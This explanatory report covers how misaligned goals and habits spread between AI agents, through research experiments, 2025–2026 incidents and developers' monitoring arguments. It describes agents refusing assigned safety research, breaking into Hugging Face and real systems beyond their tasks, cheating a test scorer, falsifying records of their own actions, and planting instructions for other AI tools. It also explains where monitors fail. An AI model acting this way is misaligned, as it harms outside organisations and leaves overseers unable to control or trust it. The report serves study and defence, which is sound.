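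The models may have resisted partly because they noticed that the history was not theirs. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 afterwards, it correctly disowned 88% of the histories. They included no genuine histories for comparison, so it is unclear how often it would have disowned its own work. If models can tell that a history is not theirs, it is harder to test whether they would continue their own misconduct. This matters less for studying spread between agents, where the earlier work does come from another agent and noticing this would be a protection. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 pushed back against inserted reasoning in 49% of cases when the subject was trivial and 87% when it was ethics or the model's own alignment. It was no better at recognising the text as foreign on the serious subjects, so the extra resistance seems to have been a response to what the text said.

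How the old text is presented also affects whether a model follows it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models examples of risky financial advice and measured how often they then gave misaligned answers to other questions. The rate was zero when the examples appeared as quoted documents, but rose to 68% when the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style. When the examples were laid out as the assistant's own past answers, the same request raised the rate from 3.9% to 52.3%. This suggests a shared document full of bad behaviour is less dangerous than a handover note that asks the next agent to carry on in the same way.

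In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Das, Tay and colleagues tested such notes on newer models. A system prompt gave the first agent a misaligned goal that it could not pursue in its current session, for instance because it lacked a permission. The agent could write to a memory that later sessions would load. A second agent, with a neutral system prompt and an unrelated task, then had the opportunity to act on the goal. A run counted as a success only if the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out. In one of the 20 scenarios, carrying it out meant reporting an innocent bank customer for fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in seven of eight runs, and in none when the first agent had a neutral prompt.

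Across ten models, 58% of runs succeeded when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. That prompt could also hint that the goal should carry over to later sessions. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, with no stated goal and no instruction to save anything, 18% of runs still succeeded, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 was at 13%. A run counted as a success only if the first agent left a note and the second followed it, so second agents that had a note may have followed it more often than these rates suggest.

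Both rates probably overstate the danger from ordinary agents, because an automated search had picked the system prompts that worked best on each model. But a goal could last once it was in memory. Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, and in five of the eight cases where the memory kept growing, the last agent still acted on the goal about as often as at the start. The goal faded in the other three, which were the most harmful cases tested. In one of them, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning into the memory.

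The two agents could run different models. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the second agent, carried out the goal in two of eight runs when it also played the first agent, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash played the first agent. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently less likely to write such a note than to follow one. A weaker model that readily leaves notes could therefore influence a stronger one that would rarely start the same plan itself.

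### Comparison with open persuasion

The experiments measured different things, so the table compares the routes only roughly.

| Route | Reach in tests | Strength | What a reader of the text would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | 20 hops for messages that call for an action | About half of newcomers, for messages tuned on Claude Haiku 4.5 | The idea and a request to pass it on |
| Conformity | Whole groups of 50 agents | Decides the group's stated opinion on some questions, has no lasting effect on others | The opinion, but no attempt to persuade |
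| Subliminal signals | Five hops | Very weak by the end of the line | Talk about a number, but not the preference it carries |
| Continuation | One handover, in some cases after 100 unrelated sessions | 0% to 7% in the sabotage test, 18% to 58% with memory notes | The earlier plan, if anyone reads the history or memory |

Open persuasion remains the best-demonstrated way for a new aim to spread over many hops. Conformity may move a whole group quickly, but only once a majority appears to agree, so it is more likely to finish the spread of an idea than to start it. If persuasion wins over a minority, conformity might then spread the idea to the rest of the group as agents see how many others have adopted it. In some of the 2026 incidents, agents did cite what their peers were doing.

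Continuation seems the most worrying of the three quieter routes, because in tests it led capable models to take harmful actions, not only to state opinions. But it does not make an idea self-spreading. An agent that acts on the note has no reason to write a new one, so spread depends on how many later sessions load the original. This makes a shared store far riskier than a private memory.

Subliminal signals would be the hardest for a reader to detect, but their effects so far are too small to be of much practical concern. That could change if someone found stronger signals than three-digit numbers, or signals that carry a drive to contact other agents as well as a preference, but neither has been shown.

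### One model in many roles, and more shared reading

Using the same model for most of the agents in a network would most help subliminal signals spread, since the link between a number and a preference may exist only in that model. It could also make conformity worse. The models that De Marzo and colleagues compared tended to lean the same way on most questions, and models from the same family agreed more closely. Agents from a different developer might hold a firmer view, and in the earlier example, six agents that firmly supported A were enough to bring a group of 50 back from B. Mixing models would help less against continuation, since goals passed easily between different models in the memory experiments.

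If agents read more of each other's work, they would see more clearly what the majority is doing, and each would be fewer hops from any source of a subliminal signal. Weckbecker and colleagues expect these signals to spread best in networks where a central agent talks to all the others, because the signal fades with each hop and such networks have few hops.

It is less clear whether better models will follow the majority more. Within each of the three families that De Marzo and colleagues compared, the larger model tended to conform more, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew as the group got larger, while the models' own biases weakened. Both trends would make large groups of capable agents more likely to get stuck. But these agents had no evidence except the number of others on each side. A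 capable agent that can compare reports, as in Anthropic's August tests, may conform less and follow the majority mainly when it has no better evidence, as is often the case with questions of value.

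## Cases of unplanned spread in 2025 and 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose an idea and gave it to the first agent. Ideas and habits have also spread between models, or between separate runs of one model, without anyone planning it. These incidents are more realistic than experiments, but they have no control group. Agents running the same model on the same task may reach the same conclusion separately, so similar behavior is weak evidence that they influenced each other. A record of what each agent read before it acted is much better evidence, and one exists for the largest incident.

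### Ideas that people carried in 2025

In the earliest cases, people did most of the spreading. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, said a faulty update had made the bot echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours. People widely quoted and joked about the replies. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the jokes, and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI then changed the system prompt.

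The name had gone from a model's output to the public web and back into a model's context in about a week. People spread it because they found the replies shocking or funny; Grok made no attempt to spread it. xAI could stop this cycle easily because the name came back mainly through search.

The personas Adele Lopez described in her September 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* lasted longer. From about April 2025, some people who had long conversations with ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, came to believe they had awakened a conscious being. The personas talked about spirals, recursion and the rights of AI systems. They also helped their users write texts to post online, including "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in a new chat. A seed has both parts of a self-spreading idea, but each hop needed a person willing to copy the text.

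Lopez worked from public posts and so couldn't establish how often a seed worked. Similar personas are also weak evidence of copying, since two instances of a model left to talk freely tend to drift towards the same subjects anyway. OpenAI interrupted many of these relationships in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it soon brought the model back for paying customers after many users protested.

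### A scruple in a shared notebook

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook. One agent recorded discomfort with its task there, and others adopted the view and refused parts of the work. Webull reports that the human operators didn't notice until a manual review three days later. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the case as a refusal to find innovative misalignment techniques, which suggests that the agents objected to research on how models can go wrong.

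The idea that spread was an ethical objection to the task, not a harmful goal. Anthropic's report, as thezvi quotes it, calls a model's computation misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. An agent that openly declines a task it finds troubling might well not count as misaligned under that definition. The problem was that the people running the project didn't know the work wasn't being done. For three days, they could have mistaken the missing results for evidence that there was nothing to find.

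A notebook written in plain language is easy to inspect, unlike the unreadable memory bank in the earlier example of a note about AI welfare, but someone still has to read it.

The note's contribution is less certain. The agents ran Claude models and worked on the same task, so some might have refused it without reading the notebook. The note came before the other refusals, which is some evidence that it influenced them. To measure the effect, Anthropic could give the same task to agents with an empty notebook and count how many refuse. Even if the note had a large effect, a harmful aim would not necessarily spread as easily through the same notebook. Unlike a scruple about safety research, a harmful aim does not fit what developers teach these models to care about.

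### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they could all reach the same internal service for installing software, and they found a way to leave each other messages there.

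OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, study the incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

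Agents were leaving messages for each other before the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the first post to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down, and OpenAI's rebuild erased all the messages. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board by a different method.

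No text connected the old board to the new one, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the old board existed, so the habit probably survived in the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agent that started the busiest board didn't know others had opened one about five hours earlier, so at least two agents had come up with the idea separately after the rebuild. The other agents picked it up when they found the messages. Within three hours of the first post on the main board, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

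Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they worked together to look for a way to trick the program that would score them. The board's founder gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received an assignment traceable to this newcomer.

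This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about the scorer. Only about 20% of the board's agents took part at first. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated it and posted the result. Participation then rose above 90% within hours, although some agents probably helped only briefly.

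### Influence or shared aims

An agent's stated reasons help separate its peers' influence from its own aims. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
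| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their own task, but some cited the other agents. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". This resembles the conformity experiments, except that the agent used the majority to justify an action and not only an opinion.

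The table probably understates the board's influence. Many agents learned there that Hugging Face might hold something useful and how to get in, but they often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. The board seems to have changed what agents believed was possible and worth trying much more than what they wanted. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers had no time to check them carefully. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, often uncritically sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

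The participation rate of over 90% applies to an unusual group. Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents on the board were also at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

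The board's conventions provide clearer evidence of copying. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long to read, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The next morning, another agent looked at a mailbox, reasoned that it would be easier to handle than the full list, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This was the first clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found, and it came after agents had invented the mailbox separately at least twice.

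A method for falsifying the record of an agent's own actions also spread. Three agents seem to have worked out such a method independently, but few others took it up. A fourth agent then posted its version with reusable code, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records. The researchers' timestamps are approximate, so the order isn't certain. If it is right, the method spread widely once other agents could use it without working it out themselves, much as the most durable messages in the virus chain came with text to copy.

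Restraint could spread too, though it rarely did. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked on the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but no others seem to have followed its example. In all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

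The attack lost most of its participants early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. The researchers don't know why. By then, all eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had gone. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, but the board stayed up until OpenAI closed it on 20 July. Before it closed, a later group of agents discovered the board and adopted the message-signing system that earlier agents had invented. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that others had left in the same service and used it to regain administrator access. Later agents could therefore pick up both habits and abilities from stored material after the agents that developed them had stopped running.

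### Offers left in public

A few days later, something similar happened on the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. The institute gave the seven models it tested internet access and turned off some safety filters. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

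One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. On 28 July, an alert about unusual network traffic led AISI to stop all the runs within an hour.

The reuse is strong evidence of influence, because an agent can't use another's account without having found it. The rest of the misconduct may instead have had a common cause, since all the agents had the same challenge and in some runs an error in the prompt led them to believe it had no legitimate solution. AISI attributes most of the 19 unauthorised actions to a sustained effort by one agent, so the spread was small compared with that on OpenAI's message board. That agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI tools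 might read and follow them. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the attempts.

Anderson distinguishes between ideas that spread from one agent to another and cases where something in a shared environment affects many agents at once, such as an impossible task or a misleading file in a codebase that thousands of agents open. The cause affects how the behaviour can be stopped. Removing the first holder may stop an idea that spreads by persuasion, but it won't fix a broken task that keeps leading new agents to the same conclusion. The OpenAI incident involved both causes, since impossible tasks led agents to look for shortcuts and hundreds of them then found the same one through the board.

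### Training models to work as subagents

It is odd that agents with separate tasks obeyed unfamiliar agents. One explanation is that developers increasingly train models to work as subagents under a lead agent. A model rewarded for acting on messages from other agents may learn to cooperate in general, even with agents that have no authority over it. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to each other.

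The evidence for communication is stronger than the evidence for obedience. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. When the company reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised communication channels when their official collaboration tool was turned off. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents initially generalised the behaviour from training with the official tool.

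Evidence of deference comes mainly from the board. A quarter of the agents in the table joined the attack partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, so that the group could learn from the results. One hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but agreed after others urged it to. Another reasoned that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay for two hours, and apparently gave in when a colleague held it to its promise.

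These agents may not have given up much. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, and the one with the large budget reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero. The agents also shared the goal of beating the scorer, so the incident is weak evidence of whether an agent would abandon its own goal for a group's conflicting one. They did not obey consistently either. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

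Other parts of the training could also explain the behaviour. OpenAI found that the models had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe their surroundings for shortcuts, and a board full of shortcuts would attract such a model even if it had no tendency to defer. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's suggestion that collaboration training might explain why agents treated requests as instructions, but they did not investigate it. Anderson adds that Anthropic probably trains its models similarly, which would fit Mythos 5's behaviour, but this is unconfirmed. A direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them with collaboration tasks, and compare how they respond to assignments from unknown agents.

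If the explanation is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because people want agents that take direction from a lead. Training agents to resist other agents also has drawbacks. Anthropic attributed some of Claude's lying and price-fixing in business simulations partly to training meant to protect it from hostile agents. A team needs agents that can tell their lead from a stranger who writes like one, which is harder when any agent can post under any name, as on OpenAI's board.

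### Do ambitious goals spread better?

The agents in these incidents had modest goals, such as passing a test. Some researchers expect future groups to pursue more ambitious ones, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more to gain from recruits. An agent can usually finish a spreadsheet alone, but one that aims to change how its developer treats AI systems will need other instances to share that goal, including instances that start after its own session ends.

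As an invented example, suppose one agent in 100 has an ambitious goal and tries to recruit others in half of its encounters, while the other 99 have narrow goals and try to recruit in 1% of theirs. Ambitious goals then account for about a third of all recruitment attempts. But if the agents they approach accept a narrow goal half the time and an ambitious one only 5% of the time, ambitious goals account for only about one successful recruitment in 20. The argument therefore holds only if agents don't refuse ambitious goals much more often than narrow ones, and AI supremacy failed to spread on three of the six models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried.

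Anderson, whose argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen, divides the process into formation, drift and selection.

Formation concerns which agents look for help. An agent is more likely to seek out others when it can't reach its goal alone, and as models improve, the agents that get stuck will increasingly be those with the most ambitious goals. The OpenAI incident supports only the first claim. Agents there mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were broken, not because their goals were ambitious.

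Drift happens within an existing group. If members occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals should lead to more recruiting and gradually replace the others. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the incident is evidence against it. The agents gained control of valuable systems and kept working on the test. Their most active early coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when others found no connection. Many agents wanted more infrastructure and credentials, but for their work on the test. Five days may be too short for goals to drift, and having a narrow goal didn't make the agents safe, since it led them to break into another company.

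If people or accidents keep shutting groups of agents down, selection will tend to leave groups that are persistent and hard to notice. Anderson points to the board that agents rebuilt after OpenAI had erased it. But the step from persistence to ambition is weak. The habit that survived the rebuild was leaving notes, which is useful for the most ordinary tasks. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models also persisted with no ambition behind it.

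A broader objection is that selection among ideas is much weaker during use than during training. Training compares an enormous number of attempts and adjusts the weights after each batch. Notes and messages go through far fewer rounds of copying, and the model that reads them stays the same. Judging notes by longer-term results also leaves time for fewer rounds. In six months, agents that keep whichever notes helped with the day's work go through about 180 rounds of selection, while agents that judge notes by how a six-month project turned out go through one. Strong selection therefore favours tricks that help quickly over long-term plans to gain influence.

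On this view, the spread of text is unlikely to make a model seek power if training has not already done so, and the faults most likely to spread are those that developers have already seen in training. The OpenAI incident fits this prediction well, because cheating had increased during the research model's training and then spread on the board.

The objection is weaker if agents plan ahead instead of relying on selection. An agent that cares about a distant outcome can write a note so that later instances will keep it, without many rounds of selection. Such planning also makes more sense in use than in training, because an agent's work usually disappears when a training exercise ends, while an agent on a long project can expect its successors to inherit what it leaves behind. People may also give agents ambitious goals directly, through larger and longer assignments. If developers start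 to retrain models continually on their daily work, selection during use could become as strong as it is in training.

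## How a spreading idea is noticed and removed

An idea that spreads among the agents inside a company usually leaves text at each step, and someone may read it. Anthropic includes this in its official case that its models are safe to use. It accepts that an agent might acquire a bad aim and try to pass it on, but expects people or monitoring software to notice before the aim reaches enough agents to do serious damage.

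### The argument from visibility

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It considers two kinds of information that instances might share. One is unusual text that triggers context-dependent misalignment, meaning harmful aims that a model shows only in some situations. The other is a complex plan, such as steps for different instances to carry out, with signals to coordinate them.

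Suppose an Opus 4.6 agent working on code comes across a text that gives it a harmful aim. Anthropic reasons that the agent would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context, so it would need to spread the aim to other sessions. It could try to do this by changing shared code, sending internal messages or asking a user to post something on social media. All of these channels carry plain text and are monitored by software or employees. If a large piece of unusual text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so staff could probably intervene in time. The first attempt might also fail, or make agents behave so erratically that people noticed sooner.

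At the time, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the prompts from most employees who used Claude Code. As a hypothetical example, suppose each instance holding the idea produces one relevant prompt, and the monitor checks 10% of these prompts and recognises the idea in a fifth of those it checks. Each holder then has a 2% chance of being detected. The monitor would catch the idea about 33% of the time if it had 20 holders, and about 98% of the time if it had 200. The argument is therefore much stronger for hundreds of instances than for dozens.

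This calculation overestimates the chance of detection because it treats each prompt as an independent chance to catch the idea. When agents copy an idea word for word, the monitor checks the same text every time, so if it misses the idea once, it will probably miss it again. If there is a 30% chance that the monitor cannot recognise the idea at all, the chance of catching it is at most 70%, however far the idea spreads.

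Anthropic also reported that its monitors did not cover some internal uses of its models or any outside use, and that nobody had tested them from end to end. It had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably employees report bad behaviour. It warned that an attacker who tampered with training data could give agents detailed instructions for coordinating, so they would not have to work out a plan and share it.

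### From February to August

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied the same argument to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but with more conditions. Anthropic now acknowledged that agents might write text people cannot interpret, or find a channel nobody monitors. It considered this risk low because Mythos Preview did not seem to use encoded reasoning in training, and because recent models often struggle to write ciphers that a monitor can't decode. It no longer argued that an agent would lack the means to cause a catastrophe within one context. It also now argued that visibility limits the risk only where an attack takes days or people can repair the damage.

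The April update also discussed outside channels, such as agents talking to each other on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic thought this risk was low because few customers had Mythos Preview, and because an idea that came back into the company would face the same oversight as one that started there. The first reason weakened in June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

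Another calculation in the April update depends on agents being unable to coordinate. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, but even then it is only 44% for three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. A model will therefore usually attack either never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give monitors more chances to notice. But the attempts are independent only if instances cannot agree on which of them should act. A plan in a shared store could let them agree, so this calculation relies on Anthropic's other argument, that such a plan would not spread unnoticed.

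Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. None of its eight main claims about misalignment is specifically about spread between instances. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. For most reversible harm from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model that takes harmful actions will probably try several times, that many of the attempts will happen where monitors can see them, that monitors will catch at least one, and that Anthropic will then limit the harm. If each of these four steps were 90% likely given the earlier ones, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

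The four steps could apply to a spreading idea as well as to a single agent, but they depend more on agents' lack of stealth than on which channels agents use. thezvi doubts the third step because the dangerous kind of misalignment may look much like the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Monitors could then flag it repeatedly without anyone treating it as an emergency.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low. In a later document on its models, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the August report also cautions that models may understand human oversight better than researchers believe, which would help them exploit gaps in the monitoring.

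### How long it took people to notice

People do not always read agents' messages in time, even when the messages are in readable text. Anthropic's staff took three days to find the objections that agents had recorded in a shared notebook. OpenAI's agents kept up their message board for twelve days in July. The board is a difficult case for the visibility argument, because it was a text channel that reached hundreds of instances. However, it does not test the argument directly, because Anthropic limits its argument to uses with safeguards like its own.

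Anthropic has had longer delays. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. The search found three break-ins to real systems, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. It missed another set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth break-in in August. The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A record of it already existed when Anthropic published its February argument about that model, but nobody had recognised it.

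These break-ins did not involve a spreading idea, and they happened in tests, not in the internal use that the argument covers. Still, thezvi asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice misbehaviour in its logs when it found the first three break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. Safeguards can also be missing without anyone realising, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap that lasted eleven months.

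Searching is much easier once people know what to look for. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Staff who had noticed one copy of a self-spreading idea could search for others in a similar way, provided agents had not reworded it.

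Anthropic is more cautious about monitoring than the visibility argument is. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. It also disclosed that AI systems assigned to assess other models had shown misaligned behaviour. A monitor might also be persuaded by a self-spreading idea, because it has to read the idea to detect it.

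### If agents become better at hiding

Redwood Research largely agreed with the April analysis as a description of Mythos Preview, but objected that it relies on the model being poor at long-term planning and stealth, which will probably soon stop being true. A more capable agent might also be able to bypass the text channels. If it could run copies of itself outside the company's control, those copies might tamper with other agents' memory files or with the software that runs those agents, leaving no message for an employee to find.

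Redwood Research expects the danger from aims that first appear during use to require less capability than the danger from a model that hides bad aims from the end of training onwards. A model that hides bad aims has to get through most of its tests without revealing them. If the aim first appears during use, the model doesn't have to deceive the auditors who examine it before release, because there is nothing yet for them to find. For example, an agent might consider acquiring more computing power only when a large real assignment puts it within reach.

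Anthropic could reply that earlier models showed no such spread and that the next will resemble them. Redwood Research considers this argument weak because the abilities that make spread possible improve from one model to the next. There are also now known cases of spread. Grok's "MechaHitler" name spread in 2025, and Anthropic has since had its own case with the notebook, though the idea that spread there was a moral scruple.

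A second reply is that clumsy attempts would come first and alert people, because the agents don't plan when to begin. Redwood Research answers that agents with no good opportunity may not try at all, so attempts could happen mostly where they can succeed. This is plausible for an agent with a long-term goal, but an agent that cares only about its current task can't wait for a better moment and may take more risks.

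Redwood Research also criticised Anthropic for leaving spread out of the April update's overall assessments, although one section had discussed it. Redwood Research recommended treating spread as a separate risk pathway, and asking whether a model's aims stay stable during use instead of assuming that they do. The eight pathways in the August report do not include spread between instances.

Other developers had published less. Redwood Research found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control, though OpenAI's gave considerably more relevant evidence, for example about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk as a whole but did not mention spread during use. Some of these reports are now out of date. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November report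 on GPT-6.2 describes controls on internal use and stronger protection against unauthorised behaviour by its models. Such controls might limit spread even if introduced for other reasons.

The same OpenAI report supports Redwood Research's prediction about stealth. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning. thezvi thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but doesn't expect this to last.

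METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view of Anthropic's case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

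METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led METR to make minor changes, but none to the conclusions. The review is about misalignment in general, not spread. However, it questions the quality of the monitoring and how long models will remain poor at hiding, and the visibility argument depends on both.

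### Why clearing agents one at a time can fail

People who notice an idea still have to remove it before the remaining holders spread it again. Suppose all ten agents on a team hold an idea. In each session, every agent talks to three colleagues, and a holder has a 50% chance of persuading a colleague who lacks the idea. If an operator clears one agent's files, that agent talks to three holders in the next session, so its chance of staying clear is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The operator could keep clearing one agent after every session indefinitely and make almost no progress.

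The table gives the average result if the operator clears several agents at once. It assumes that partners are chosen at random and that newly persuaded agents start passing the idea on in the next session.

| Agents cleared at once | Holders left | Expected holders after the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Clearing more agents at once leaves fewer holders of the idea and makes each cleared agent less likely to meet one. But if the operator misses a single holder, two or three agents will hold the idea after one session. An operator who can't reliably tell which agents hold the idea may therefore have to reset every agent, including those that seem unaffected.

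The operator doesn't have to clear every agent at once if cleared agents become immune. If they always refuse the idea, for instance because of a warning in their system prompt, the operator can clear one per session and finish in ten sessions. Partial immunity may be enough. If the warning cuts a holder's chance of passing on the idea from 50% to 10%, a cleared agent that talks to three holders stays clear 73% of the time, and clearing one agent per session should eventually free the whole team.

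The operator can also stop every agent before inspecting the files. Stopped agents can't persuade each other, so the idea can't spread while people check the files one at a time. This interrupts all the agents' work, but it preserves notes that a complete reset would erase.

A reset also has to cover every place from which the idea could return, including shared notes, code comments, searchable archives and backups. Even that may not be enough, because clearing files does not change the agents' tasks or the model's weights. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board soon after a rebuild erased the old one, probably because many still had impossible tasks and the habit of leaving notes had entered the weights.

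An operator who restores files from a backup needs one made before the idea arrived. If staff notice the idea after three days, the agents lose three days of notes, but after seven months a clean backup may no longer exist or may be too old to be useful. Early detection therefore makes removal easier as well as limiting the damage.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Most proposed countermeasures make agents somewhat less useful, because an idea spreads through the same memory and messages that agents need for their work. Redwood Research suggested several of them in 2025, before anyone had tested them against a self-spreading idea.

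A developer could give groups of agents separate memory stores. A note can reach all 1,000 agents that share one store, but only 100 if the developer divides them evenly among ten. Useful lessons will also stay within each group, so agents may have to solve the same problem ten times. If people or software copy the best notes between stores to avoid this, they could copy a persuasive idea too.

Some agents could work without any long-term memory. They would do poorly on long projects but might be suited to approving payments or reviewing code. Agents that do keep long-term memory would be easier to inspect if their memory files were readable.

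Periodic resets work better if a company clears every agent at the same time. If it resets each agent weekly but on different days, every cleared agent returns to working with agents that may still hold the idea, as in the ten-agent example. Resetting all of them on Sunday night would avoid this, but the whole team would start Monday without its recent notes.

A developer could regularly ask agents whether the shared memory contains anything that seems to be spreading, since most agents will not hold the idea at first. But an agent that reads the idea and agrees with it may choose not to report it. Redwood Research therefore also suggests looking at statistics, such as how often agents refer to a note, and checking which notes change agents' behaviour. Useful tips spread as well, so a person would have to judge which popular notes are a problem.

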